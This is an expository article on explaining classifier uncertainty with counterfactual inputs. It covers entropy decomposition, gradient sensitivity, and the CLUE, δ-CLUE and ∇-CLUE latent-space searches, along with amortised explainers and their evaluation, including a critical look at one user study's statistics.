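# Amortised counterfactual explainers for model uncertainty

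## What does it mean to explain a model's uncertainty?

A counterfactual explanation of uncertainty, or uncertainty counterfactual, is a changed version of an input, close to the original, for which a machine-learning model becomes certain. Comparing it with the original shows what made the model uncertain. Researchers at first found each counterfactual by running a separate optimisation. An amortised explainer is a model that is trained once and then outputs an explanation for any new input in a single pass. The subject combines explainable AI, which tries to make the outputs of complex models intelligible to people, with uncertainty quantification, which measures how far those outputs should be trusted.

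Suppose a classifier of handwritten digits sees a scrawl whose upper loop does not quite close, and gives 7 a probability of 0.51 and 9 a probability of 0.49. A counterfactual about the predicted class would show the smallest change that turns the answer from 7 to 9. That change could be a few grey pixels, and it could leave the model just as uncertain, with 7 at 0.49 and 9 at 0.51. An uncertainty counterfactual shows a change that makes the model confident, such as closing the loop to make a clear 9 or removing the stray stroke to make a clear 7. Comparing the changed image with the original shows which strokes made the model uncertain. *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (Ley, Bhatt and Weller, 2021) includes a similar example, an ambiguous digit that resolves most easily into a 7 or a 9.

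A bank's model can be unsure about a loan applicant. A counterfactual about the decision would give the income at which she would have got the loan. An uncertainty counterfactual might show that the model becomes certain if her age is changed from 22 to 35. That is of little use to her, but a data scientist at the bank might suspect that the training data include few young borrowers, and collect more. *Getting a CLUE* (Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues, 2020) proposes this use, and also proposes showing doctors which features of a patient made the model unsure, so that they know what to investigate.

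Antorán and colleagues argue against explaining a prediction while ignoring its uncertainty. An uncertain prediction may well be wrong, and it may depend more on accidents of training, such as the random starting weights, than on the input, so an explanation of it would partly describe those accidents. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a test that fits this argument. The test added columns of pure noise to several datasets and applied SHAP, a standard method for dividing a prediction among its features. SHAP attributed substantially more of the prediction to the noise where the model lacked knowledge. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) proposes withholding feature explanations in such cases and telling the user that the model lacks training. An uncertainty counterfactual is more specific than this message because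 it identifies the features involved.

### Putting a number on uncertainty

A classifier with K classes outputs probabilities p₁ to p_K, and predictive entropy, written H, measures how spread out they are:

$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log_2 p_k$$

H is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. It is 0 when one class has all the probability. An even split between two classes gives 1 bit, a 0.9 to 0.1 split gives about 0.47 bits, and an even spread over ten digits gives about 3.32 bits.

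An ordinary neural network computes its probabilities from one set of weights, although many other sets would fit the training data about as well. A Bayesian neural network keeps a probability distribution over weights and averages the predictions over it. Nobody can compute that average exactly for a network of useful size, so practitioners estimate it from samples. Antorán and colleagues stored 300 sets of weights for their digit classifier and 100 for each model of tabular data. An ensemble instead averages the outputs of several copies of the network, each trained from different random starting weights and on different random batches. The benchmark in *probly* (2026) uses ten copies. Monte Carlo dropout switches off random parts of a single network on each pass. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues, 2026) uses it and a close relative instead of ensembles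 because ensembles require so much computation. Each method produces M probability vectors, one for each sampled set of weights, copy or pass. Their average is the prediction, and the entropy of that average is the total uncertainty.

That total mixes two things. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or class overlap in the data, and more data would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the right model, and more data could reduce it. The usual way to separate them compares the entropy of the average with the average of the members' entropies:

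$$\underbrace{H[\bar p]}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H[p_m]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\left(H[\bar p] - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H[p_m]\right)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

Here p_m is the output of member m and p̄ is the average. The epistemic term equals the mutual information between the label and the weights, which is how much knowing the right weights would reduce uncertainty about the label.

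If there are two classes and the averaged prediction is 0.5 for each, the total uncertainty is 1 bit, but quite different ensembles can produce that average.

| Members' probability for the first class | Total (bits) | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every member gives 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Half give 0, half give 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Half give 0.1, half give 0.9 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

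When every member gives the loan applicant a 0.5 probability of repaying, this would mean that people like her repay about half the time, and another thousand records of such people would not settle whether she will repay. When half the members confidently predict that she will repay and half that she won't, the training data did not determine the answer, and more records would probably help. This formula calculates the epistemic part from differences between members' predictions, so it is always zero for a single network.

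The formula comes from information theory. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (2017) applied it to Bayesian neural networks, and *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, describes it as standard for choosing which examples to label next and for detecting inputs unlike the training data. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) prefers a split based on variance because the entropy version violates some axioms for uncertainty measures. In the last row of the table, the epistemic share is 53% by entropy but would be 64% by variance (0.16 out of 0.25). *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) argues, more fundamentally, that a term's formula alone does not make it epistemic, and that whether it counts as epistemic depends on what one treats as the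 predictor and which sources of randomness one leaves in.

The model's uncertainty estimate can also be wrong. Antorán and colleagues trained a Bayesian neural network on two moons, a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents. Epistemic uncertainty should grow in every direction away from the data, but the network's estimate grew only along the vertical axis. A point far to one side could therefore be assigned low epistemic uncertainty, and an explanation based on that estimate would repeat the error.

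### Gradients of uncertainty

Given a number for uncertainty, the obvious way to trace it to the inputs is to take derivatives. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Predictive Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, did this in what they called uncertainty sensitivity analysis. For each feature i one computes how fast the uncertainty U changes as that feature changes, drops the sign, and averages over the N test points:

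$$I_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left|\frac{\partial U(x_n)}{\partial x_{n,i}}\right|$$

They worked on regression, where the model predicts a quantity, so U was a standard deviation rather than an entropy, with separate versions for the epistemic and aleatoric parts. In a toy problem where one variable set the shape of the curve and another set the noise level, the analysis correctly assigned epistemic uncertainty to the shape variable and aleatoric uncertainty to the noise variable. The analysis was more useful on data from a naval gas turbine. The air temperature and air pressure at the compressor inlet had almost no influence on the prediction but a large influence on epistemic uncertainty, because each was constant throughout the dataset and the model was never trained on other values.

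Derivatives can find a hole in the data, at least when there are few features. But they rank features over a whole test set and don't explain any one input, and Depeweg and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking is based on each variable in isolation. To explain a single input, one can keep the sign of each derivative and move the input in the direction that lowers uncertainty fastest. Antorán and colleagues tried this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels. The entropy fell, but the picture looked like noise, with ink on pixels that are blank in every digit. The sensitivity scores for the entire test set also resembled white noise. Real digits occupy a thin region of the space of 784 pixel values, often called the data manifold, and the direction that lowers uncertainty fastest usually leads out of it.

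This argument applies to using a raw derivative as an instruction for changing the input, not to gradients in general. Most current work explains uncertainty by giving each feature an importance score. Schiller and colleagues compared ways of doing this on wine-quality data and MNIST. Gradient-based methods gave more repeatable scores than methods that perturb the input, and responded more reliably when the experimenters raised epistemic uncertainty. Those methods score the features for each member's prediction and measure how much the scores vary between members. But a pixel's score does not show what value the pixel should have had.

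### Changed inputs, and keeping them realistic

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) introduced counterfactual explanations for automated decisions about people in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. In their example, a lender refuses a loan to an applicant with an income of £30,000 who would have got it with £45,000. A counterfactual explanation gives the values of certain variables that led the model to return one score, and different values that would have led it to return another, with all else the same. The best explanation describes the "closest possible world", the one that requires the least change. Such explanations require no access to the model's inner logic, and they don't describe what causes what outside the model.

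To find one, Wachter and colleagues hold the weights of the model f fixed and adjust the input. Starting from x, with y′ as the desired output, they look for the x′ that solves

$$\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\,\bigl(f(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + d(x, x')$$

where the first term penalises missing the target and d measures the distance from the original. In practice they solve for x′, raise λ, and repeat until the output is close enough to y′. For d they suggest adding up the absolute changes, each divided by the typical spread of its feature, because this tends to alter a few features and leave the rest alone.

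The formula does not restrict x′ to inputs that could exist. On records of law students, with race coded as 0 or 1, a version of the search with a cruder distance measure returned race values of 0.3 and −0.4. When the experimenters forced race to be 0 or 1, the search changed one student's grade-point average from 3.7 to −1.6 and another's from 2.7 to 8.4. Rescaling the features brought the grades back to plausible values, and a rule can exclude fractional race values or, in an example from Antorán and colleagues, an age of −10. Such rules do little for images, because a picture can be nonsense even when every pixel has a legal value. Wachter and colleagues point out that, with the right distance measure, their search is the same problem as making an adversarial perturbation, a change to an image that people can barely see and that flips the model's answer. They thought counterfactuals for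 images would need more research before anyone could rely on them.

Generative models are the usual remedy, and for uncertainty the common choice has been the variational autoencoder, or VAE. Its encoder network compresses an input into a short list of numbers, the code, and its decoder network turns a code back into an input. Training rewards faithful reconstruction and keeps the codes close to a simple bell-shaped distribution, so that nearby codes decode to similar inputs. The space of all codes is called the latent space. For MNIST, Antorán and colleagues used codes of 20 numbers in place of 784 pixels. Their method, CLUE, searches the latent space for each uncertain input, balancing low uncertainty against closeness to the original. The search evaluates only decoded images, so it is unlikely to produce scattered specks, because the decoder has learned to draw digits.

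The protection depends on how good the VAE is, and the VAE may reconstruct an unusual digit as a more common one before the search begins. *LeapFactual* (2025) adds that an ordinary latent space entangles the features that determine the class with those that don't, and that a search through it can stall when gradients shrink as they pass back through the networks. In *Synthesising Counterfactual Explanations via Label-Conditional Gaussian Mixture Variational Autoencoders*, Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2025) address the related problem of keeping counterfactuals robust to small changes in the input or the model. They train a VAE whose latent space has several typical points for each class, and move inputs towards those points.

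### Paying once

A search of this kind starts from nothing for every input, even if it has just solved a nearly identical one. Amortisation means spreading a cost, and in computing it means paying for optimisation once, in training, and then answering each query cheaply. Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, describes the general setting as a family of problems, one for each context x, in which the aim is to find

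$$y^\star(x) \in \arg\min_{y} f(y; x)$$

An uncertainty counterfactual replaces an uncertain input x with the input y* that minimises f. For each candidate y, f is the model's remaining uncertainty at y plus a weighted distance between x and y. If similar inputs have similar solutions, a network can learn to map x to y*. We can train it either to copy solutions already found by search or to lower f directly, averaged over many inputs.

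A VAE's encoder is an example of amortisation. It outputs a good code for an image directly, without searching for the best one. Amos reports that encoding a batch of 1,024 MNIST images took 0.4 milliseconds, while optimising the codes from scratch to the same quality took 8 seconds. He puts the speed-up at 25,000 times, though the rounded timings give 20,000. He expects amortisation to work best when solutions are predictable and the range of contexts is not too wide.

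An amortised explainer may produce worse explanations than a method that computes each one separately, because one shared function has to serve every input. Researchers call this loss the amortisation gap. *Efficient XAI Techniques*, a survey by Chuang, Wang and colleagues (2023), compares the two approaches for feature attribution on a census dataset. SHAP took about 0.99 seconds per person with an error of 0.0021, while a trained explainer took 0.00015 seconds with an error of 0.007. The trained explainer was about 6,600 times faster with about three times the error, which is acceptable for some purposes but not others.

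An attribution model can train on scores computed by a slower method, but Chuang and colleagues note that counterfactuals usually have no known correct answer to train on. Ley and colleagues avoided this problem with GLAM-CLUE, which trains a mapper on groups of inputs that the model is certain about and groups that it is uncertain about. The mapper is a function that moves an uncertain input's code to a place where the model should be certain.

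## How is an explanation found for one input at a time?

Counterfactual Latent Uncertainty Explanation (CLUE), a method from Antorán and colleagues, searches a VAE's latent space. The search changes only the latent code and keeps the weights of the classifier and the VAE fixed.

### The CLUE search

Call the uncertain input x₀, and write μ(z) for the input that the decoder produces from a code z. CLUE minimises the cost

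$$\mathcal{L}(z) = H\bigl(y \mid \mu(z)\bigr) + d\bigl(\mu(z), x_0\bigr)$$

where H is the classifier's uncertainty about the label y of the decoded input and d is a weighted distance from the original:

$$d(x, x_0) = \lambda_x \lVert x - x_0 \rVert_1 + \lambda_y\, d_y\bigl(f(x), f(x_0)\bigr)$$

The λₓ term sums the absolute changes in all the features, which again favours changing only a few. The λ_y term compares the model's predictions f for the two inputs, using cross-entropy for classification and squared error for regression. H can be any differentiable measure of uncertainty, including aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty alone.

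The search then runs as follows.

1. Encode x₀ and take the encoder's average output as the starting code z₀.
2. Decode the current code z into an input x.
3. Run x through the classifier and compute its uncertainty.
4. Add the weighted distance between x and x₀ to get the cost.
5. Pass derivatives back through the classifier and the decoder to find how the cost changes with each number in z, and move z in a direction that lowers the cost.
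6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the cost stops falling, then decode the final code.

For step 5, Antorán and colleagues use Adam, a common form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each number separately, with a learning rate of 0.1. The search runs for 3 to 35 iterations, stopping early if three iterations in a row each lower the objective by less than 1% of its starting value.

The weight λₓ sets how much the input may change for a given drop in uncertainty. Antorán and colleagues chose it separately for each dataset so that the uncertainty and the distance had similar sizes. For MNIST they used 25/784, or about 0.032. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, turning one black pixel fully white adds 0.032 to the objective, so removing one unit of entropy offsets at most about 31 such changes. If a digit has an entropy of 0.9, a counterfactual with an entropy of 0.1 and 15 pixels' worth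 of change has an objective of 0.1 + 0.48 = 0.58. One with an entropy of 0.02 and 30 pixels' worth of change has an objective of 0.98, which is higher than the unchanged digit's 0.9.

The main experiments used a λ_y of 0, which left the predicted class free to change. Raising λ_y made the class change less often, but a strong penalty generally removed less uncertainty. On MNIST, with λ_y around 0.7, the classifier unexpectedly made fewer errors on the counterfactuals than on the original digits.

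The search's starting point also affects the explanation it finds. Antorán and colleagues compared starting from the encoder's output with starting from a code of all zeros. On MNIST, both removed similar amounts of uncertainty, but the encoder's output led to smaller changes to the image. They suggest that the encoder's output is already near a low point of the distance term, so the search moves away only where a change greatly reduces uncertainty. The difference was slight on credit data, and they found none on three smaller tabular datasets.

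The display for an image shows the counterfactual minus the original, with each difference squared but its sign kept, which makes small differences fade. For tabular data, the display highlights every changed category, but highlights a continuous feature only if it has moved by at least 15 percentile points of the training data.

### What the latent space adds

Balasubramanian, Sharpe and colleagues (2020), in *Latent-CF*, tested latent-space search on the related problem of changing a classifier's answer. Their search, which has no distance term, encodes the input and follows the gradient in latent space until the decoded input reaches a chosen class probability, such as 0.5. Turning 4s into 9s and 9s into 4s this way changed about 30% of the pixels, nearly all of them around the digit. Gradient descent directly on the pixels changed 97% of them, mostly by small amounts. On loan data with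 six features, both methods changed the same five features every time. Searching in latent space therefore seems to matter most for inputs with many features, where a direct search has many ways to fool the classifier. A plain autoencoder did about as well as a VAE, so the benefit came mainly from searching a smaller space.

Antorán and colleagues varied the capacity of their VAE to see how much CLUE depends on it. A small VAE removed much of an MNIST digit's uncertainty just by encoding and decoding it. The counterfactual then differed from the original wherever the VAE had failed to copy it, and these differences had nothing to do with the classifier. With larger VAEs, the counterfactuals were just as certain and needed smaller changes. A practitioner can check for this problem by measuring the uncertainty of the VAE's reconstruction before the search starts.

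Antorán and colleagues say that, for an input unlike the training data, CLUE returns the nearest equivalent that resembles the training data. In their example, the input was a malformed digit, and CLUE returned a plausible digit with a corrected lower part. Given a photograph of a shoe, the search would presumably also return a digit, which would differ from the photograph across most of the image. That difference would show that the input is unlike the training data, but not which of its features to examine.

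Inputs on which known classes overlap are probably easier to explain, because confident examples of each class should lie nearby. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* offers some support for this. Across ten datasets, counterfactuals that change the class tended to be more consistent for inputs with higher aleatoric uncertainty.

### Why one input has many answers

The objective usually has many local minima in latent space, because different inputs can make the classifier confident and several may be about equally close to the original. For example, an ambiguous handwritten digit could become a clear 7 or a clear 9, and each can be written in several ways. Gradient descent moves downhill from its starting point, so it finds only one of these minima.

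Antorán and colleagues give an example from COMPAS, a dataset of American criminal defendants that they used to predict reoffending. The model was uncertain about a woman over 45 with a felony charge and one prior conviction. It became certain if the charge was changed to a misdemeanour and the prior conviction was removed. It also became certain if she was instead a man between 25 and 45 with the same charge and record. Someone who saw only the first change would attribute the uncertainty to her criminal record, and someone who saw only the second would attribute it to her age and sex.

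Adding random noise to the starting code and rerunning the search can produce several explanations for the same input. Five runs on each of 11 uncertain MNIST digits produced counterfactuals of different classes that all resembled the original. In rare cases, a run barely reduced the uncertainty, which the paper attributes to an unlucky starting point.

Ley and colleagues object that these restarts can keep finding low points in one small region, or can move far from the original because nothing limits the distance. The way noise is added contributes to this. Adding it separately to each of a code's 20 numbers puts most starting codes at similar distances from the original, so few start much nearer or farther.

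### δ-CLUE: searching within a fixed distance

Ley, Bhatt and Weller (2021), in *δ-CLUE*, limit the search to a ball of radius δ around the original code:

$$z_{\delta} = \arg\min_{z:\, \lVert z - z_0 \rVert_2 \le \delta} \mathcal{L}(z)$$

They run the search many times from different starting codes inside the ball. One way of choosing a start is to pick a random direction and then a random distance between 0 and δ. Another is to place starts along the lines from z₀ to the nearest confident training example of each class. If a gradient step takes the code outside the ball, they move it straight back to the surface:

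$$z \leftarrow z_0 + \delta\,\frac{z - z_0}{\lVert z - z_0 \rVert_2}$$

Their printed pseudocode omits the leading z₀, and this omission would put the code on a ball around the origin instead of around z₀. At the end, they keep only the results whose uncertainty is below a threshold. Because the ball already limits how far the code can move, they can set λₓ to 0 and minimise uncertainty alone.

One test used the 8 digits in the MNIST test set that the classifier was most uncertain about, with 100 searches per digit and a ball radius δ from 0.5 to 3.5. Larger values of δ gave counterfactuals with lower uncertainty but farther from the original image. Restoring the distance term, with λₓ at about 0.03, brought the counterfactuals much closer to the original with a modest increase in uncertainty. A user can therefore adjust this trade-off through δ, which sets a hard limit on how far the code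 can move, and λₓ, which sets the penalty for changing the input.

When δ was small, almost every search ended on the surface of the ball. The classifier was still becoming more certain when the search hit that limit, so the result depended on δ as well as on the model. With a larger δ, more searches settled at low points inside the ball. The right δ also depends on the VAE. Longer codes needed a larger δ to reach the same low points. Shorter codes gave more diverse counterfactuals for a given δ, but only because the VAE reconstructed the original badly, so some of that diversity was spurious.

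Neither control measures distance as a person would. Ley and colleagues shifted a digit without changing its shape and found that simple distances, in pixels or in codes, were already unreliable at a shift of 5 pixels. A search that penalises such distances may reject a digit that a person would see as the same one, slightly moved.

Small balls usually contained counterfactuals of only one class, and larger balls contained more classes. Random starts found more classes than starts on the lines towards training examples. The codes that gradient descent reached from 100 random starting codes gave far better counterfactuals than the starting codes themselves, although random sampling alone was faster.

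The 100 searches covered the possibilities inefficiently. For one digit, the prominent answers were 7s and 9s, a good 2 appeared only late, and no search found a 1, a 3 or a 6. Ley and colleagues infer from this that the digit needed more than 100 searches. But the ball may have held no confident 1, 3 or 6, and the results fit either explanation. Many of the counterfactuals were redundant, because different starts led to the same low point or to near copies of the same digit. The worst were both uncertain and distant, so someone still had to choose which ones to show.

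One way to summarise such a set is to weight each class by the inverse square of the lowest cost found for it, then scale the weights to form a distribution over labels. If the lowest cost is 0.5 for a 9 and 1 for a 4, the 9 gets four times the weight. Ley and colleagues computed this distribution for a digit the classifier had misclassified. The distribution describes which confident digits lie near the input, but they did not test whether it predicts the true label better than the classifier's own probabilities.

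### ∇-CLUE: optimising for diversity

Instead of running many searches and hoping that they end in different places, one can reward the differences directly. Ley and colleagues do this in ∇-CLUE, whose name is short for "diverse CLUE". It optimises k codes together and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(z_1,\dots,z_k) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathcal{L}(z_i) - \lambda_D\, D(z_1,\dots,z_k)$$

where D measures the diversity of the set and λ_D is its weight. After each step, every code that has left the ball returns to the surface, as in δ-CLUE. With λ_D at 0 the method is δ-CLUE. If the ball is also unlimited, k is 1 and the search starts at z₀, it is the original CLUE.

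They define six measures of diversity. Each can be useful for evaluating a set of explanations, even if that measure would be a poor target for optimisation.

| Measure | What it computes | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Determinant | det K, where each entry of the matrix K is 1 / (1 + distance between two counterfactuals) | Expensive for large sets |
| Average pairwise distance | Mean distance over all pairs | No fixed upper limit; depends on the scale of the data |
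| Coverage | Largest increase plus largest decrease in each feature, averaged over features | One all-black and one all-white image reach the maximum |
| Prediction coverage | Highest probability that any counterfactual gives to each class, averaged over classes | Reaches 1 only with at least as many counterfactuals as classes |
| Distinct labels | Share of the classes that appear in the set | Cannot rise once every class has appeared |
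| Entropy of labels | How evenly the counterfactuals are spread over the classes | Probably of little use with two classes |

The determinant comes from determinantal point processes, a family of probability models that favour varied sets. *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (2019) had already used them to produce sets of counterfactuals that change a prediction. For two counterfactuals at distance r, the determinant is

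$$\det K = 1 - \frac{1}{(1+r)^2}$$

which is 0 if they are identical, 0.75 at a distance of 1 and about 0.94 at a distance of 3. Most of the reward therefore comes from separating near copies, and there is little to gain from pushing distant counterfactuals even farther apart. In a larger set, a single exact duplicate makes the determinant 0 however varied the others are. Average pairwise distance lacks this property, because one remote counterfactual can make up for several duplicates. *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025) uses the same kind of determinant for class-changing counterfactuals, with a tiny constant added to the diagonal of K to keep the calculation stable.

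Ley and colleagues tested ∇-CLUE with k = 10 on the 8 most uncertain MNIST digits and the 8 most uncertain inputs in a dataset of credit-card clients. They set δ to 4 for MNIST and 1 for the credit data, ran 30 iterations, and optimised the determinant of the codes. As they raised λ_D, diversity also increased steadily by almost every other measure. Average uncertainty became slightly worse, but they judged this loss small relative to the gain in diversity. ∇-CLUE also needed fewer counterfactuals than δ-CLUE to reach the same diversity.

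The rise in average pairwise distance is unsurprising, since this measure is also higher when codes are far apart. The increases in measures based on class labels are better evidence that the counterfactuals differed in ways a user would notice, although nobody had checked any of the measures against people's judgements. The experiment was small, and Ley and colleagues acknowledge that runs with different random seeds are needed to show how stable the method is.

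The best diversity weight, λ_D, depends on k, the number of counterfactuals in the set. The determinant, the average pairwise distance and the entropy of labels all measure diversity, and all can fall as k grows because new counterfactuals resemble the old ones. A weight that works for 10 counterfactuals may therefore be wrong for 100.

Another option is to spread out the starting codes before the search. This also increased diversity, but too many spreading steps pushed the codes as far apart as the ball allowed and left the final counterfactuals more uncertain. Ley and colleagues suggest that well-chosen starts followed by ordinary δ-CLUE might work as well as ∇-CLUE, but leave this for future work.

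### A repulsion penalty that failed

A ∇-CLUE search can also find the counterfactuals one after another, rewarding each new code for adding to the diversity of the set so far. (The printed formula for this version has a plus sign before the diversity term, which would reward sameness if one minimised it as written.) Ley and colleagues also tried a simpler rule. For each counterfactual already found, with code z′, they added a penalty to the cost of the next one:

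$$\frac{\lambda_D}{d(z, z')}$$

The penalty grows as the new code approaches an old one, so it should push the new code away. In a test with 100 counterfactuals for each of the same 8 digits and δ = 4, diversity fell as the penalty became stronger, and plain δ-CLUE did better on every measure.

Stronger penalties seemed to push the codes towards the centre of the ball, possibly because the confident regions lay in only a few directions from the original. The uncertainty term would pull each new code towards a confident region while the penalty from earlier codes pushed it back, so the code could settle between them, near where it began. Ley and colleagues conclude that simple penalties of this kind are not enough, though they note that a diversity-seeking search may behave differently with a small set, such as one of 10.

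### What makes searching expensive

Every iteration requires a new estimate of the classifier's uncertainty. If a search uses all 300 sets of weights that Antorán and colleagues stored for MNIST, each iteration takes 300 forward passes through the classifier and 300 backward passes to compute the gradient. A CLUE search that runs for the full 35 iterations then takes 10,500 passes in each direction, compared with 350 for an ensemble of ten networks.

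Searching for several counterfactuals multiplies the computation. At 30 iterations each, 100 δ-CLUE searches for one digit take 900,000 forward passes and 900,000 backward passes. A ∇-CLUE search for 10 counterfactuals takes 90,000 of each, and also computes the determinant at every iteration. Reaching the same diversity with fewer counterfactuals therefore saves computation and makes the explanation easier to read.

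The total number of passes grows with the number of inputs. Antorán and colleagues set their thresholds so that roughly the most uncertain fifth of the test points needed an explanation. For MNIST, that is about 2,000 of the 10,000 test images, and one CLUE search for each could take 21 million passes in each direction. Early stopping reduces this number. Processing many inputs at once on a graphics processor shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the number of passes. Ley and colleagues identify the uncertainty estimate as the bottleneck in their experiments, and warn that the timings may not carry over to other models.

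Users also have to run more searches to choose the settings, trying several values of δ, λₓ and λ_D to see the trade-offs. Ley and colleagues suggest that the distance from an input's code to its nearest neighbours in the training data could indicate a sensible δ in advance, which would avoid some of these searches.

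## How can an uncertainty explanation be checked, and does it help people?

CLUE looks for inputs that make the classifier certain, so the classifier's certainty about those inputs proves little. A change can lower uncertainty by exploiting a flaw in the classifier, without resolving the ambiguity in the input. Antorán and colleagues found that one gradient descent step on the pixels of the uncertain digits in the MNIST test set lowered the classifier's entropy by 0.60 on average. That is nearly as much as the 0.63 for CLUE, even though the gradient step produces noise.

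A better check would use each input's true uncertainty, which real datasets don't record. For example, each MNIST image has one label, and nobody knows what fraction of people who drew exactly that shape would have meant a 4.

### A test with a known truth

Antorán and colleagues get around this by testing explanations on artificial data, drawn from a model whose probabilities they can compute.

1. Train a generative model on the inputs and labels of a real dataset, and treat it as the truth. They use a kind of VAE that can predict any part of a record from the rest, so it gives a "true" probability for each label of any input.
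2. Draw artificial inputs and labels from this model, and train a Bayesian neural network and CLUE's own VAE on them.
3. Draw more artificial inputs, pick out those that the network is uncertain about, and generate a counterfactual for each.
4. Use the true model to compute how uncertain the counterfactuals' labels really are, and how plausible the counterfactuals are as inputs.

For aleatoric uncertainty, the measure is the average fall in true uncertainty between the original x₀ and the counterfactual x_c:

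$$\Delta H_{\text{true}} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[H_{\text{true}}(y \mid x_0) - H_{\text{true}}(y \mid x_c)\bigr]$$

Suppose the true model gives a digit equal chances of being a 4 or a 9. If the network classifies the counterfactual as a 9 with high confidence but the true model still gives equal chances, uncertainty under the true model falls by 0, so the explanation isn't rewarded for exploiting the network's flaw.

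Epistemic uncertainty is a property of the network, so the true model has no value for it. Antorán and colleagues instead measure how much the network's prediction error falls, taking the true model's most probable label as the right answer:

$$\Delta \text{err} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\text{err}(x_0) - \text{err}(x_c)\bigr]$$

This measure is indirect, because a network can lack knowledge about an input and still guess its label correctly.

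The experimenters compared CLUE with two baselines. Local sensitivity takes a single gradient step. U-FIDO learns which features to replace and fills them in with the values a generative model expects given the remaining features. Each method has a setting that trades the size of the change against the uncertainty removed. The experimenters tried many values of this setting, scaled both quantities to run from 0 to 1/√2, and kept the value that came closest to the ideal of removing the most uncertainty with no change. The score is the distance from that ideal, with 0 the best and 1 the worst. Leaving the input alone would score 1/√2, about 0.71, because it changes nothing and removes no uncertainty.

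| Dataset (features) | Epistemic: gradient step | Epistemic: CLUE | Epistemic: U-FIDO | Aleatoric: gradient step | Aleatoric: CLUE | Aleatoric: U-FIDO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT, law students (4) | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| COMPAS (7) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| Red wine (11) | 0.69 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Credit (23) | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.63 |
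| MNIST (784) | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.50 |

On MNIST, the gradient step scored 0.66 and 0.68, hardly better than leaving the digit unchanged, although on real digits it had lowered the network's own entropy almost as much as CLUE had. The test therefore detects the kind of false explanation it was built for. CLUE was clearly best on images, but results on tabular data were mixed. Across all ten comparisons, CLUE and U-FIDO each scored best in four. On COMPAS, no method did better on epistemic uncertainty than leaving the record unchanged.

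A second version of the test penalised counterfactuals that were less probable than the original under the true model, instead of penalising large changes. According to the paper's text, CLUE did best in eight of ten comparisons, but the table shows six wins and a three-way tie at 0.707. CLUE's advantage on MNIST was large for aleatoric uncertainty, where it scored 0.15 and U-FIDO scored 0.52.

One objection is that the "truth" is itself a kind of VAE, which might favour an explainer that uses a VAE. Antorán and colleagues reply that the true uncertainty depends on how labels follow from inputs, while CLUE's VAE models only the inputs. They also reply that U-FIDO uses a generative model too, so it would have the same advantage. The second reply doesn't apply to the gradient step, which uses no generative model.

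The same comparison on real data used the distance to the nearest training example as the measure of plausibility. CLUE removed the most uncertainty per unit of distance on four of the five datasets, and U-FIDO was slightly ahead on wine. This suggests that the artificial data did not distort the ranking much. But the uncertainty in this comparison is the network's own estimate, so only the artificial data can show whether actual ambiguity fell.

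### The CLUE user study

Antorán and colleagues ran a forward-simulation study to test whether people can use the explanations. In this kind of study, participants predict how a model will treat a new input. Each question showed a record the network was uncertain about, a record it was certain about, and a new record. Participants had to say whether the network would be certain about the new one.

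In one COMPAS question, the uncertain record was of a white man under 25 who had reoffended before and had one prior conviction. The certain record was of a black man of the same age with the same charge, who had not reoffended and had no prior convictions. The new record matched the certain one except that the man was Hispanic.

Forty graduate students in machine learning took the survey, ten for each of its four versions. The versions differed only in the certain record, which was a CLUE counterfactual, the result of a gradient step, a random certain record from the test set, or a real record that a person chose as similar to the uncertain one. A pilot participant selected the new records and paired each with a similar uncertain record, so that the researchers' preferences would not shape the questions. The person who chose the certain records for the last version had not seen the new ones.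 Each version had 18 questions, half on the LSAT data and half on COMPAS.

| Certain record shown | All questions | New record was certain | New record was uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLUE counterfactual | 82.2% | 71% | 96% |
| Real record chosen by a person | 62.2% | 38% | 93% |
| Random certain record | 61.7% | 31% | 100% |
| Gradient step | 52.8% | 21% | 93% |

These percentages imply that the network was certain about ten of the new records and uncertain about eight. Someone who always answered "uncertain" would have scored 44%. Participants who saw random records gave that answer to 83% of the questions, so their perfect score on uncertain records is weak evidence of understanding. CLUE's advantage came almost entirely from helping people recognise when the network would be certain.

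Antorán and colleagues report p-values of about 2 × 10⁻⁵ for CLUE against the human-chosen records, 1 × 10⁻⁵ against the random ones and 3 × 10⁻⁹ against the gradient step. With ten people in each group, a rank test that counts each person once cannot give a p-value below about 10⁻⁵. The tests must therefore have treated the 180 answers in each group as separate observations, although answers from the same person, or to the same question, are related. Antorán and colleagues acknowledge that the observations may be dependent but argue that the p-values are low enough anyway. A gap of 20 percentage points could well remain significant under a stricter test, but the evidence is weaker than these p-values suggest.

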